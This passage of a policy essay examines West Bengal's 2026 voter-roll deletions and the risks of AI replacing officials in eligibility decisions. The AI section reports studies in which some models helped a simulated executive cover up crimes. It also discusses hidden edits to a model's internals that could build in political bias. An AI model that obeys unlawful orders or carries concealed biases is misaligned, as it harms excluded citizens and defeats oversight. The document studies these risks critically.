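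When the Commission published the final roll on 28 February 2026, about 6 million names were still undecided. About 700 judicial officers from West Bengal and two neighbouring states took over the cases, according to Deccan Herald. The Hitavada's *SIR in WB* (2026) reports that by the end of March they had decided 4.74 million cases and were deciding 175,000 to 200,000 a day. That is 250 to 290 a day for each officer, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Chief Justice Kant said he was "quite happy and very optimistic" about the progress.

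The judicial officers deleted 2.72 million of the names, about 45 percent. Some deleted voters later said in an application that they had received neither a notice nor a reasoned order (Jain, 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*).

### The 9.08 million deletions

The India Forum's *How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal's Election* (2026) divides the deletions into three kinds and compares two of them with the Muslim share of each constituency's population.

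| Reason for deletion | Names deleted | As a constituency's Muslim share rose |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, shifted, dead or duplicate | 5.82 million | Deletions fell |
| Adjudication, mostly of discrepancies | 2.72 million | Deletions rose |
| Other removals from the draft roll | 0.55 million | Not reported |

The total is about 12 percent of the roll before the revision, which Asianet Newsable puts at 76.6 million names. Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* reports a fall of 15.2 percent, but that figure seems to include the 6 million undecided names among the deletions.

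The routine deletions of absent, relocated, dead and duplicate voters came from household visits. Many were surely correct, because any roll of this size contains millions of people who have died or moved since the last full revision. No independent survey has checked how many were wrong. The rate of these deletions was lower in Muslim areas, possibly because people in some other places, such as central Kolkata, move more often.

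The adjudicated deletions disproportionately affected Muslims in the two constituencies for which The India Forum gives figures by religion. In Nandigram, Muslims are about 23 percent of the population but made up 95.5 percent of the people deleted after adjudication. A Muslim resident was therefore about 70 times as likely as a non-Muslim resident to lose a registration this way. In Bhabanipur, a Kolkata constituency, Muslims are about 20 percent of the population and made up 40.1 percent of these deletions, which made a Muslim resident about 2.7 times as likely to be deleted. The SABAR Institute, a research group, produced both sets of figures. Nandigram is an extreme case and may not be typical of the state.

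The first check found few suspects along West Bengal's border with Bangladesh. In the Muslim-majority districts of Malda and Murshidabad, unusually few voters had failed to link themselves to the 2002 roll, and suspicion centred on these districts only when the software began looking for discrepancies. This weakens an argument that defenders of the revision could make, that a check that finds illegal immigrants will find more of them among Muslims because Bangladesh is mostly Muslim. An immigrant could have claimed a stranger as an ancestor, and the limits on age and number of descendants might expose that, but a difference in spelling is much weaker evidence of such a fraud.

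### Did the deletions change the result?

Adjudicated deletions exceeded the winner's margin in 49 of the state's 294 constituencies. The BJP won 26 of these seats, the TMC 21 and the Congress party two. The TMC had won 48 of them in 2021, but its losses there are weak evidence that the deletions helped the BJP, which gained 131 seats across the state and won a smaller share of these 49 seats (53 percent) than of all seats (70 percent). The deletions may still have helped the BJP, because the 49 seats have more Muslim voters than average and the party might have done even worse there without the deletions.

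A count of deletions larger than the margin shows only that a different result was possible. In a single seat with two main parties, the margin formula reduces to:

**Share of missing votes the runner-up needs = ½ + margin ÷ (2 × missing votes)**

The table applies this to five seats that the BJP won. It assumes that everyone deleted after adjudication was eligible and that 90 percent of them would have voted.

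| Constituency | BJP margin | Adjudicated deletions | Share the runner-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajarhat New Town | 316 | 24,132 | 50.7% |
| Satgachhia | 401 | 8,785 | 52.5% |
| Raina | 834 | 11,284 | 54.1% |
| Jangipara | 862 | 5,432 | 58.8% |
| Jangipur | 10,542 | 36,581 | 66.0% |

If only half of the deleted people were eligible, the required share rises to 58 percent in Raina and 82 percent in Jangipur. In seats as close as Rajarhat New Town and Satgachhia, the TMC needed only a slight lead among the missing voters. The deletions therefore probably changed the winner in a few seats, though nobody can say which.

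The adjudicated deletions almost certainly did not decide who would govern the state. The BJP won 207 seats, according to NDTV's *Mamata Banerjee Claims SIR Impacted Bengal Poll Results, Top Court Responds*, and needed 148 for a majority. If the TMC had won all 26 BJP seats where these deletions exceeded the margin, the BJP would still have had 181. The TMC counts 31 such seats, which would leave the BJP with 176. The BJP also led the TMC by about 3.2 million votes statewide, more than the total number of adjudicated deletions. These comparisons leave out any effect the revision had on people who stayed on the roll, such as discouraging them from voting or angering them enough to turn out.

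The argument that the revision caused the TMC to lose its majority depends on also counting the routine deletions. The India Forum counts them in two scenarios.

| Scenario | BJP seats | TMC seats |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 207 | 80 |
| All 26 disputed BJP seats go to the TMC | 181 | 106 |
| The India Forum's worst case | about 117 | about 172 |
| The India Forum's proportional case | 166 | 121 |

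The worst case assumes that every deleted voter would have voted for the runner-up and that all 188,000 people added by February voted for the winner. It covers only seats that changed hands, and it returns 92 of them to the TMC. This requires millions of dead, absent and duplicate voters to cast ballots. It also leaves out the TMC's own narrow wins. Total deletions exceeded the margin in 53 seats that the TMC won and 105 that the BJP won. If the same assumption were applied to all of these seats, the TMC would lose its 53, and the BJP could keep a small majority with about 155. The India Forum describes the worst case as a test of sensitivity, not a prediction.

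The proportional case is more realistic. It restores all the deleted voters, assumes they would have turned out at the same rate as others in their constituency, and splits their votes by the constituency's 2021 vote shares. It also removes the 188,000 additions, using 2026 vote shares. Together, these changes move 59 seats from the BJP to the TMC and 18 from the TMC to the BJP.

The 18 seats are hard to reconcile with this method. Wherever the TMC came first in 2021, restoring voters at that year's vote shares would increase its lead over the BJP. The BJP gained all but five of the seats that changed hands in 2026, so the TMC had come first in 2021 in at least 75 of the 80 seats it won in 2026. The method could therefore have moved at most five of the TMC's seats to the BJP. The figure of 166 should be treated with caution until someone repeats the calculation with the full data.

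Both scenarios also omit about 500,000 voters the Commission added in April, because it did not publish their numbers by constituency. Nobody outside the Commission can check whether those additions favoured either party.

The Commission denies that the deletions affected the outcome. It opposed a request by the TMC politician Derek O'Brien for new elections in the 31 seats, Roy reports in *SIR did not affect electoral results*. It pointed out that the TMC had also won 21 seats by fewer votes than the number of adjudicated deletions, according to Jain's *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss* (2026). The TMC won all five of the seats with the most deletions, which were in Malda and Murshidabad, according to Hindustan Times' *Amid 'vote chori' row, poll body's Bengal data points to seats* (2026).

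These facts show that heavy deletions did not always lead to a BJP win, but they are weaker evidence that the deletions had no effect. If most of the deleted voters preferred the TMC, restoring them would have increased its margins in the seats it won, and the deletions could have changed the result only in seats the BJP won narrowly.

More fundamentally, nobody can know how the people deleted from the roll would have voted. They cast no ballots, and knowing the result could affect their answers to a survey taken now. Estimates can rule out some claims, such as the claim that adjudicated deletions alone gave the BJP its majority, but they cannot establish what the result in a particular seat would have been without the deletions.

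In their study of American election rules, Grimmer and Hersh were concerned only about laws that strongly reduce the turnout of a large and politically uniform group. The adjudicated deletions reduced turnout to zero among those affected, who made up about 3.5 percent of the old roll. They seem to have included a disproportionate number of Muslims, most of whom voted for the TMC in 2021. The West Bengal revision therefore likely had a much larger effect than an ordinary American identification law, but a much smaller one than a Southern literacy test.

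### The appeals

People removed from the roll after adjudication could appeal to one of 19 tribunals under former high court judges. The state voted on 23 and 29 April, and the Supreme Court ruled that people could vote if a tribunal accepted their appeals by 21 April for the first date or 27 April for the second. A pending appeal gave no right to vote, and in early April the Court refused to put people back on the roll while they waited, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *WB SIR*.

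More than 99 percent of the appeals were undecided when the elections took place, according to Alt News. Almost no one had therefore got back on the rolls through an appeal in time to vote. Lawyers told the Supreme Court that even some of the people conducting the election could not vote in it.

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, which Bar and Bench calculates was only about one in every 46. The voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 of the decided appeals (91 percent), according to the state election office's reply to a member of parliament. This result suggests that the hurried hearings in the spring were unreliable, and it confirms that tens of thousands of voters were wrongly excluded.

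But the 91 percent rate does not apply to everyone deleted. People with good documents are more likely to appeal, and those who know they are ineligible have little reason to. The tribunals did not choose cases at random and may have begun with the simplest. The figures are not broken down by who filed each appeal, so some of the people counted as included may have already been on the roll and stayed on after an objector's challenge. These appeals also provide no information about the 5.82 million routine deletions.

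The number of eligible voters wrongly removed is very uncertain. If 91 percent of the 2.72 million adjudicated deletions were wrong, almost 2.5 million eligible people lost their registration. The tribunals had restored at most 75,443 people to the rolls, or 2.8 percent of the adjudicated deletions. A random sample of deleted voters could reduce this uncertainty, but nobody has published one.

Sources also disagree about how many deleted voters appealed. In August 2026 a lawyer for the petitioners, Gopal Sankaranarayanan, told the Supreme Court that only about 0.7 million of the 3.8 million appeals came from people who had been removed. The rest came from the Commission's own officials or other people objecting to a voter's inclusion, according to *West Bengal SIR* (Jain, 2026). In September the Commission counted 2.2 million appeals from excluded voters and 1.6 million against inclusions,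 according to *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026), where a lakh is 100,000.

The Commission's count is later, and the Court has since relied on it, but no one has publicly explained why the two counts differ. The difference affects how to read the 91 percent. If 0.7 million people appealed, they were about a quarter of those deleted after adjudication and could be very unlike the rest. If 2.2 million appealed, they were about four-fifths, and a fair sample of their cases would be a good guide to everyone deleted at that stage.

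Justice Joymalya Bagchi suggested that a challenge to a result would become substantial if the number of deleted people who had appealed exceeded the winning margin. He reasoned that people who accepted their deletion could hardly be a ground for overturning the result. Counting only those who appealed would exclude many people who had died or moved away. But it would also exclude eligible voters who never received an order or could not afford to appeal, and it would not show how the deleted people would have voted. The TMC's lawyer could not apply the test because the Commission had not published the number of appeals in each constituency.

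### The Supreme Court's rulings

The petitioners against the Bihar revision argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The constitution gives it general control over elections, but Parliament has passed detailed laws on how to prepare a roll. The petitioners said that the Commission could use its general power only where those laws left a gap, and that it had instead invented a new system of forms and documents. On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision.

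While the case was pending, the Court had already made it easier for people in Bihar to discover and correct mistakes in the roll. It ordered the Commission to publish the names of about 6.5 million people missing from the draft roll, with the reasons for their omission. It also made the Commission accept the Aadhaar card, which most Indians have, as proof of identity though not of citizenship.

The May ruling did not settle whether the Commission may flag voters for logical discrepancies. On 28 October 2026, the Court said it had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim measure (Roy, *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). The judges asked how a person already on the 2003 roll could be a logical discrepancy (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). By then, officials had used the category to review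 millions of voters, and an election had taken place on the resulting roll.

Krishnan asks in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* what would happen if the Court struck the category down. The Court could order the Commission to put the deleted people back on the roll, but it has seemed reluctant to rerun the election. When the TMC's lawyer asked it to declare that the deletions were a ground for challenging a result, Chief Justice Kant replied, "How can we pass such an order?" Scroll reports that the Commission wanted the party to file an election petition, the ordinary lawsuit against a result. Candidates have 45 days after the result to file one, and the tribunals had decided almost none of the appeals by then.

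### The two commissioners and the question of intent

In September 2026 the *Indian Express* revealed a conflict inside the Commission. Hindustan Times' *SIR* (2026) reports that two of its three members, Vivek Joshi and Sukhbir Sandhu, had objected to decisions at least 14 times. The New Indian Express' *ERONet at centre of ECI dispute over control of electoral-roll database* (2026) reports that the dispute was partly over control of ERONet, the system that registration officers use to process the rolls. The two commissioners worried that the revision was moving decisions from local officers to the technology division at headquarters.

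The Commission answered that all its decisions had been "unanimous". Singh and Savyasachi (2026) report in *IE investigation* that a former chief commissioner called the dissent "unprecedented". The decisions could have been literally unanimous despite the dissent if the two members objected in writing and then went along with the result. In October, an independent study led by a data scientist supported the two members' concern about centralisation, according to Sreeharshan (2026) in the Malayalam newspaper *Mathrubhumi*.

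The objections are useful evidence because they came from inside the Commission. A panel with a government majority had recommended both men, so it is hard to dismiss them as opposition partisans. Their objections also fit the accounts of local officers who printed notices in bulk because a central program had generated them. But objecting to centralisation is not the same as claiming that the Commission wanted to help the BJP.

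No public document or testimony proves such a plan. In Madhya Pradesh, which the BJP governs, the software flagged an even larger share of voters, 41 percent, or 23.5 million people. Someone who had designed the rules to catch the TMC's supporters would hardly have wanted that result. The Commission says the revision was regular and necessary. In an affidavit quoted in The Daily Star's *Voter deletion allegations 'false'*, it calls the claims of mass deletion "false" and "fabricated".

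The strongest evidence of selective treatment is how the Commission handled the flags. Justice Bagchi observed that in West Bengal it had departed from the procedure it followed in other states. It extended the hearings there after the first check found fewer suspects than it expected, and continued after the state office acknowledged errors in the data. When judicial officers kept flagged voters on the roll, election officials appealed against many of those decisions. The published evidence cannot establish whether officials acted from a sincere belief that the roll was full of illegal immigrants or with the knowledge of which party would suffer.

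### After the election

Some deleted voters say they have also lost access to public benefits and services. In August 2026 a lawyer told the Supreme Court that the state government had begun withholding welfare benefits from them, as Outlook India reports. Others said that people had lost subsidised food and that a student could not get a certificate of residence despite a high rank in the national medical entrance examination, according to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*. The Chief Justice said that the Court could declare that deletion should not have such "ripple effects", but the Court sent the complaint about food rations to the high court in Kolkata, as Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR*.

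No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a family could lose its food benefits because of a flag for a misspelled name, under a state government that the BJP has controlled since the election. This would combine a direct route to political advantage, through the voter roll, with an indirect one, through benefits. A government could do this without a database as elaborate as Venezuela's Maisanta, because a welfare office would only have to check whether an applicant was on the roll.

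Whether the deletions entrench political power depends largely on how quickly excluded people can get back on the rolls. In early October the Commission announced that it would give them a chance to return, as Sreeharshan reports. Later that month the Supreme Court urged the Commission to seek out voters missing from draft rolls instead of waiting for them to apply, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6, 'logical discrepancy'* (2026).

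The tribunals were far too slow to do this alone. They decided about 83,000 appeals in their first four or five months. At that pace, the 2.2 million appeals from deleted voters would take nine to eleven years, but the next national election is due in 2029. Chief Justice Kant has said, "before the Parliament election comes, everything must be sorted out".

On 23 November 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and to postpone appeals against people on the roll. Previously, deleted voters had to wait in the same queue as officials trying to delete more. Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR* that the court also told the Commission to set up more tribunals, in consultation with the chief justice in Kolkata.

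The order gives priority to Kolkata, where municipal elections were due in December. More than 200,000 people in the city's municipal area have allegedly lost their registrations, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*. The eligible voters among them would already have missed one election, and any the tribunals did not restore before polling day would miss a second.

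## What changes when AI replaces officials

Nearly all the systems described so far needed officials to act on the software's output. In West Bengal, registration officers signed the notices, even if hurriedly, and about 700 judicial officers decided the disputed cases. Some recent writers on AI and political power see this dependence on people as a safeguard, and ask what would happen if AI did the officials' work too.

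### The cooperation argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who wanted to seize power has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse, stall or warn the public. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader would no longer need that help. The paper is mainly about coups, but a government that wanted to refuse benefits to its opponents would also need staff to do it, unless AI could replace them.

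*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they depend on people for taxes, labour and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. The paper compares a future AI-run state with today's rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore their taxpayers. It also says that a government might want AI administrators partly because, if it could control them, they would not "challenge authority based on personal convictions".

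*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) attributes the danger to the people or systems that stand between a ruler and the records. Under China's Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. Only the emperor could approve the reply, but he received so many documents that the draft usually became the decision. Niu argues that an AI system that selects the evidence and drafts the decision is in the same position as the secretaries.

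Davidson's group and Niu disagree about who gains control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the leader does, whereas in Niu's account the person with formal authority gradually loses control to whoever runs the drafting system, which could be a private supplier or a government technology office. Two of India's election commissioners feared something similar about their own headquarters.

The cooperation argument applies to eligibility decisions only if officials would refuse or expose enough unfair orders to matter. It also requires that AI can do their work and would obey orders they would reject, and that governments would let it decide without them.

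### How often officials refuse

The cases in earlier sections only partly support the first assumption. Many Southern registrars were eager to exclude Black voters, and in Henan five officials were enough to turn the health codes red. But a Florida election supervisor declined to use the felon list in 2000, and the St. Louis election board did not suspend the voters Missouri had told it to block. In Denton County, Texas, the elections administrator cancelled registrations even though he suspected many of the voters were citizens.

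Refusing an order and exposing it have different effects. If 30 percent of clerks refuse to apply an unfair rule and nobody takes over their files, the rule still reaches about 70 percent of the people it targets. A single disclosure, however, can end the whole scheme, and disclosure becomes more likely as more people know:

**Chance that nobody discloses = (1 − chance that one person does)^number of people who know**

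Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist or a court. If five people know, the plan has a 95 percent chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is 37 percent, and with 700 it is less than 0.1 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so punishing one whistleblower may silence the rest. Disclosure also has to reach someone who can act on it. Government lawyers doubted the legality of Robodebt before it began, but it went ahead. The safeguard therefore works best against a secret plan that most officials would recognise as wrong, and does little against one they support or believe to be legal.

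If AI replaced the officials, people would still have to write the system's instructions, test it and maintain it. But the number of people needed might be closer to Henan's five than to West Bengal's 700.

### From the counter to the system designer

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy. Rules cannot cover every case, and staff never have time to apply them all fully, so the policy the public experiences is what these workers decide to do. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had turned two Dutch agencies, which handled student grants and traffic fines, into what they called system-level bureaucracies. Software decided most individual cases, and discretion had moved to the people who translated the law into code.

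Their account applied to decisions that depend on a few recorded facts, such as a car's speed. With language models, it also applies to decisions that depend on letters, medical reports and interviews. The Indian voter-roll software could compare two names but could not read a family's explanation of why the spellings differed.

A language model can also apply standards that a rule leaves open, such as "good character" or "satisfactory evidence". *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared GPT-4's choices among hypothetical immigrants with people's choices. GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points more likely to admit an applicant fleeing persecution than one joining family, and the human participants were about 12 points more likely to. Both also preferred applicants with more education and professional jobs. This supports the assumption that AI can do officials' work, although agreeing with survey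 participants about invented profiles is easier than deciding a real claim correctly.

A model's ability to infer what an application does not state could be more dangerous. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The language models they tested still treated candidates differently depending on whether the college was historically Black or mostly white, and their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds. A model could probably infer an applicant's politics in a similar way from union membership, ties to a charity or the wording of a letter. A government with such a model might be able to identify its opponents from its ordinary files, without the petition that Venezuela's government needed.

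The more accurately a party can predict how people vote, the fewer people it needs to exclude to change a result. In the earlier example, party A needed 4,000 lost votes to erase a lead of 2,400, because only 80 percent of the excluded voters supported party B. If 95 percent had supported party B, about 2,670 lost votes would have been enough.

A change to a central model can affect every case at once. Louisiana's segregationists had to train registrars parish by parish, whereas the operator of an AI system could edit one instruction. Suppose the edit raises the refusal rate for a group of 500,000 applicants from 10 to 12 percent, which adds 10,000 refusals. An official who reviews 500 of the group's applications would see about 60 refusals instead of 50 and have little reason to suspect anything.

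Someone wrongly refused benefits could be refused again after moving to another district if both districts use the same model. The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026) quotes researchers who warn of a similar problem in hiring, where an applicant gets identical scores from two employers that use the same model.

Central control also makes a political tilt in eligibility decisions easier to remove. A new government could restore the old instruction in a day, whereas the federal government spent decades fighting Southern registrars. The tilt would become entrenched only if it kept the opposition from winning, or if the state could no longer manage without the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) calls the second problem dependency. An agency that dismisses its experienced staff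 may be unable to resume the work itself.

### Advice and decisions in 2026

In most publicly documented uses, AI prepares a decision that a person still formally makes. The British Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office set aside 9 percent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

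Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The software can approve the eligibility of simple ones, though an officer still checks whether the person may enter the country. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal. This design makes wrongful exclusion less likely, but the software could still favour one group by approving its applications faster.

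Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began a programme called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician must confirm any refusal. The contractors earn a share of the savings, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests that is unrelated to party politics.

An American visa programme comes closest to political screening. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, and would cancel visas on that basis. It is unclear how much the AI contributed. At a trial that year, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had written reports on protesters and taken many of the names from a private website. The government had little trouble finding people to do this work, which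 counts against the idea that staff would have stopped it.

There are few public examples of automated decisions in professional licensing. Wuttke and colleagues name passport renewals and driving licences as good candidates for automation, because the applications are numerous and the decisions mostly follow fixed rules.

An official who signs a decision may only be following the AI's recommendation. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants picked equally qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations severely favoured one race, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. They were online volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome, and trained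 officials might resist more. But officials also have quotas, and some in India signed thousands of notices a day.

Niu argues that checking a draft properly means doing the work again, which removes the reason for having the draft. Advice could then become the decision without any announcement, as caseloads grow and reviewers spend less time on each file.

Voters may not object at first. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When descriptions mentioned that decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and perceived control fell sharply.

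### Testing models for political bias

A direct test would give a model the same benefit or visa application twice, changing only a political detail such as volunteer work for a party, and compare the refusals. No such test published in 2025 or 2026 has been found. The nearest precedent is a 2023 hiring study by Veldanda and colleagues, which found that the language models it tested showed fairly little bias on race and gender but more on political affiliation. Those models are long out of date.

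The recent tests vary race and gender, and their results conflict:

| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Keita and colleagues | Higher salary estimates for men, by 1 to 3 percent |
| Rozado | Women chosen in 56 percent of favourable decisions, and almost no difference by ethnicity |
| Karvonen and Marks | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Some of the gap they found came from adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They also list nine earlier studies of AI in hiring, which varied names, gender, nationality or disability but not politics.

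*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) is more relevant to government because its scenarios included asylum claims and deportations. Twenty models chose between two people, and each pair appeared twice with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped. When the decision was favourable, most models tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt. An agency could therefore help or harm people by changing the order of their files, without mentioning any personal trait.

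The race and gender results are a poor guide to what a political test would find, because the direction of bias changes with the model and the prompt. Research on models' political leanings is also only indirect evidence. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with party votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The models leaned to the centre-left and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. If this bias affected decisions about applicants, which nobody has shown, it would hurt conservatives even under a conservative government. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests whether models correctly identify the parties' positions, but not whether they treat party members equally.

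Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested something closer to an actual eligibility decision in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a question that gave all the facts needed to decide whether the person qualified for an American benefit. Two models changed their answers to some questions according to the person's race, gender or age, although nobody had stated these. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, so the models may have been reacting partly to the topic. Kearney and colleagues did not compare supporters of different parties.

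All these studies test for bias that developers did not intend. A government that wanted bias could instruct the model to discriminate, or could alter the model itself. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate often failed in realistic settings, but that editing the model's internal representation of race and gender reduced the bias to under 2.5 points. Related techniques can strengthen a trait instead of neutralising it, so an operator able to edit the model's internals might be able to build in a preference that does not appear in the written instructions.

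### The case for automated decisions

Human discretion can be extremely unfair. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) also studies disagreement among American asylum judges. If a single model with fixed instructions had decided both Miami judges' cases, the success rates would at least have been much closer. Such a model would also have removed the Southern registrars' discretion.

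Officials who can resist bad orders can also resist good ones. Southern officials, for example, often evaded court orders to register Black voters. An elected government has a strong claim to have its lawful policies carried out, and people who make the cooperation argument tend to count only the cases where disobedience was admirable.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, defend AI mainly as a way to make government easier to inspect. A system can keep a complete, searchable record of each decision and who was responsible for it. Such a record would have given Henry Williams the evidence he lacked in 1898. Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions: named people must remain accountable, staff must be able to check that the system works, and agencies should not use AI where it would damage their legitimacy or long-term stability.

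They also concede that digital systems do not keep adequate records unless someone designs them to, and that replacing officials with AI could weaken a bureaucracy's "ability to resist even 'legitimate' bouts of policy extremism". Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that a bureaucracy benefits from officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question instructions or report wrongdoing.

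Records help only if outsiders can see them. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These administrations may have prevented or fixed more failures, or kept more of them out of public view. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

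AI could also help the people whose eligibility is being decided. An assistant that finds programmes, fills in forms and drafts appeals would reduce the burdens that now keep eligible people out. In West Bengal, it could have told a voter deleted from the roll which documents to bring and written the appeal in minutes, though it could not have made the tribunals faster. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. An assistant that helps with appeals might therefore still refuse to help someone get around an abusive requirement.

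The case for automation is most convincing where the rules are fair and the main problem is inconsistent or prejudiced staff. It is much weaker where the government itself is the source of the unfairness, because automation then applies the unfair rule consistently in every office.

### Whether models refuse unlawful orders

The cooperation argument also holds only if AI would do what officials would not, which depends heavily on the model. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated company chief told AI agents to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Each model faced the scenario ten times. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn employees or the authorities. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always complied, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time.

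Models also vary in how often they follow less dramatic rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as company purchasing assistants and told them about a regulation that conflicted with what the user wanted. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models broke the rule more often when the penalty was low or the wording was less commanding. Putting a law into a system's instructions therefore does not ensure that the system will follow it.

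*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) tests whether AI agents act unlawfully when nobody has asked them to. It gives them ordinary tasks that can be completed legally or illegally under European Union law, and discrimination is one of the categories. These tasks are closer to office work than a murder cover-up is, but the test does not show whether a model would resist an operator who insisted on discrimination.

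There seems to be no published test of whether AI models will follow instructions to deny benefits, visas or licences to a party's supporters. A test would be even more useful if the instructions used a proxy for party support instead of naming the party. A model might well reject an order to exclude opposition voters but still apply Zimbabwe's rule about utility bills, since proof of address is a normal requirement. A human clerk who applied that rule every day would see who was turned away and might hear colleagues discuss the reason. A model that receives one file at a time, with no memory of the others, has no comparable way to notice the pattern.

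### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when their operators tell them to break it. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen" and warn that in government such agents may be "much more willing to follow unlawful orders" than human employees are. In an article for Lawfare, they suggest that before a government can use an agent for high-stakes work, the agent should have to refuse to violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law.

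The proposal would restore some of the resistance lost when officials leave. It would also act before harm occurs, whereas lawsuits against unfair voting rules often took years. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives reasons for relying on law instead of morality. Laws come from a small number of recognised sources and are usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

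But several of the worst rules in this history were lawful when officials applied them. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting requirements in 1898, so an AI system that followed the law would have enforced the poll tax and the literacy test.

A model would also need a rule for what to do when the law is unsettled, as it was in 2026 when judges disagreed about whether the expanded SAVE system was legal. Refusing every doubtful order would let the software block an elected government's policies. Deferring to the agency's account of the law would have failed with Robodebt, because the cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was necessary, and a model that saw only that document would have had no reason to object.

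It is also unclear how reliably developers can build such systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the proposal's legal foundations and technical feasibility. Even a dependable law-following model would restrain only a government that had to use it. A government free to choose its supplier could pick one of the models that complied every time in the cover-up experiment, or retrain an open model until it stopped refusing.

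## How an audit can detect unequal exclusion

Outsiders can sometimes measure whom a government's software excludes. In an audit, an examiner, preferably independent of the system's operator, reviews its data, rules and results. To detect political bias, the auditor needs to know how many eligible people in each group lost their status, and how many got it back in time.

### Following two groups through a check

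The auditor should count each group at every stage: whom the office checks, whom the software flags, who receives a notice, whom the office removes, and who gets back on the roll before the election. In the invented example below, the office checks everyone, and the software flags 5 percent of each group.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 9,600 | 9,800 |
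| Flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Eligible people flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Eligible people flagged who received the notice | 90 | 210 |
| Eligible people removed | 30 | 180 |
| Eligible people restored before the election | 15 | 30 |
| Eligible people missing on election day | 15 | 150 |
| Wrongful exclusion rate on election day | 0.16% | 1.53% |

The office also removes everyone who is ineligible, so it removes more people from group A (430) than from group B (380). Yet an eligible member of group B is almost ten times as likely as an eligible member of group A to be missing from the roll on election day. The gap widens at every stage because group B has three times as many wrong flags, each wrong flag is twice as likely to lead to removal, and fewer of the people removed get back on in time.

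In this example, the office made 210 mistakes in its decisions about 20,000 people, so its overall accuracy (the share of decisions that were right) is about 99 percent. An office that never removed anyone would still be 97 percent accurate.

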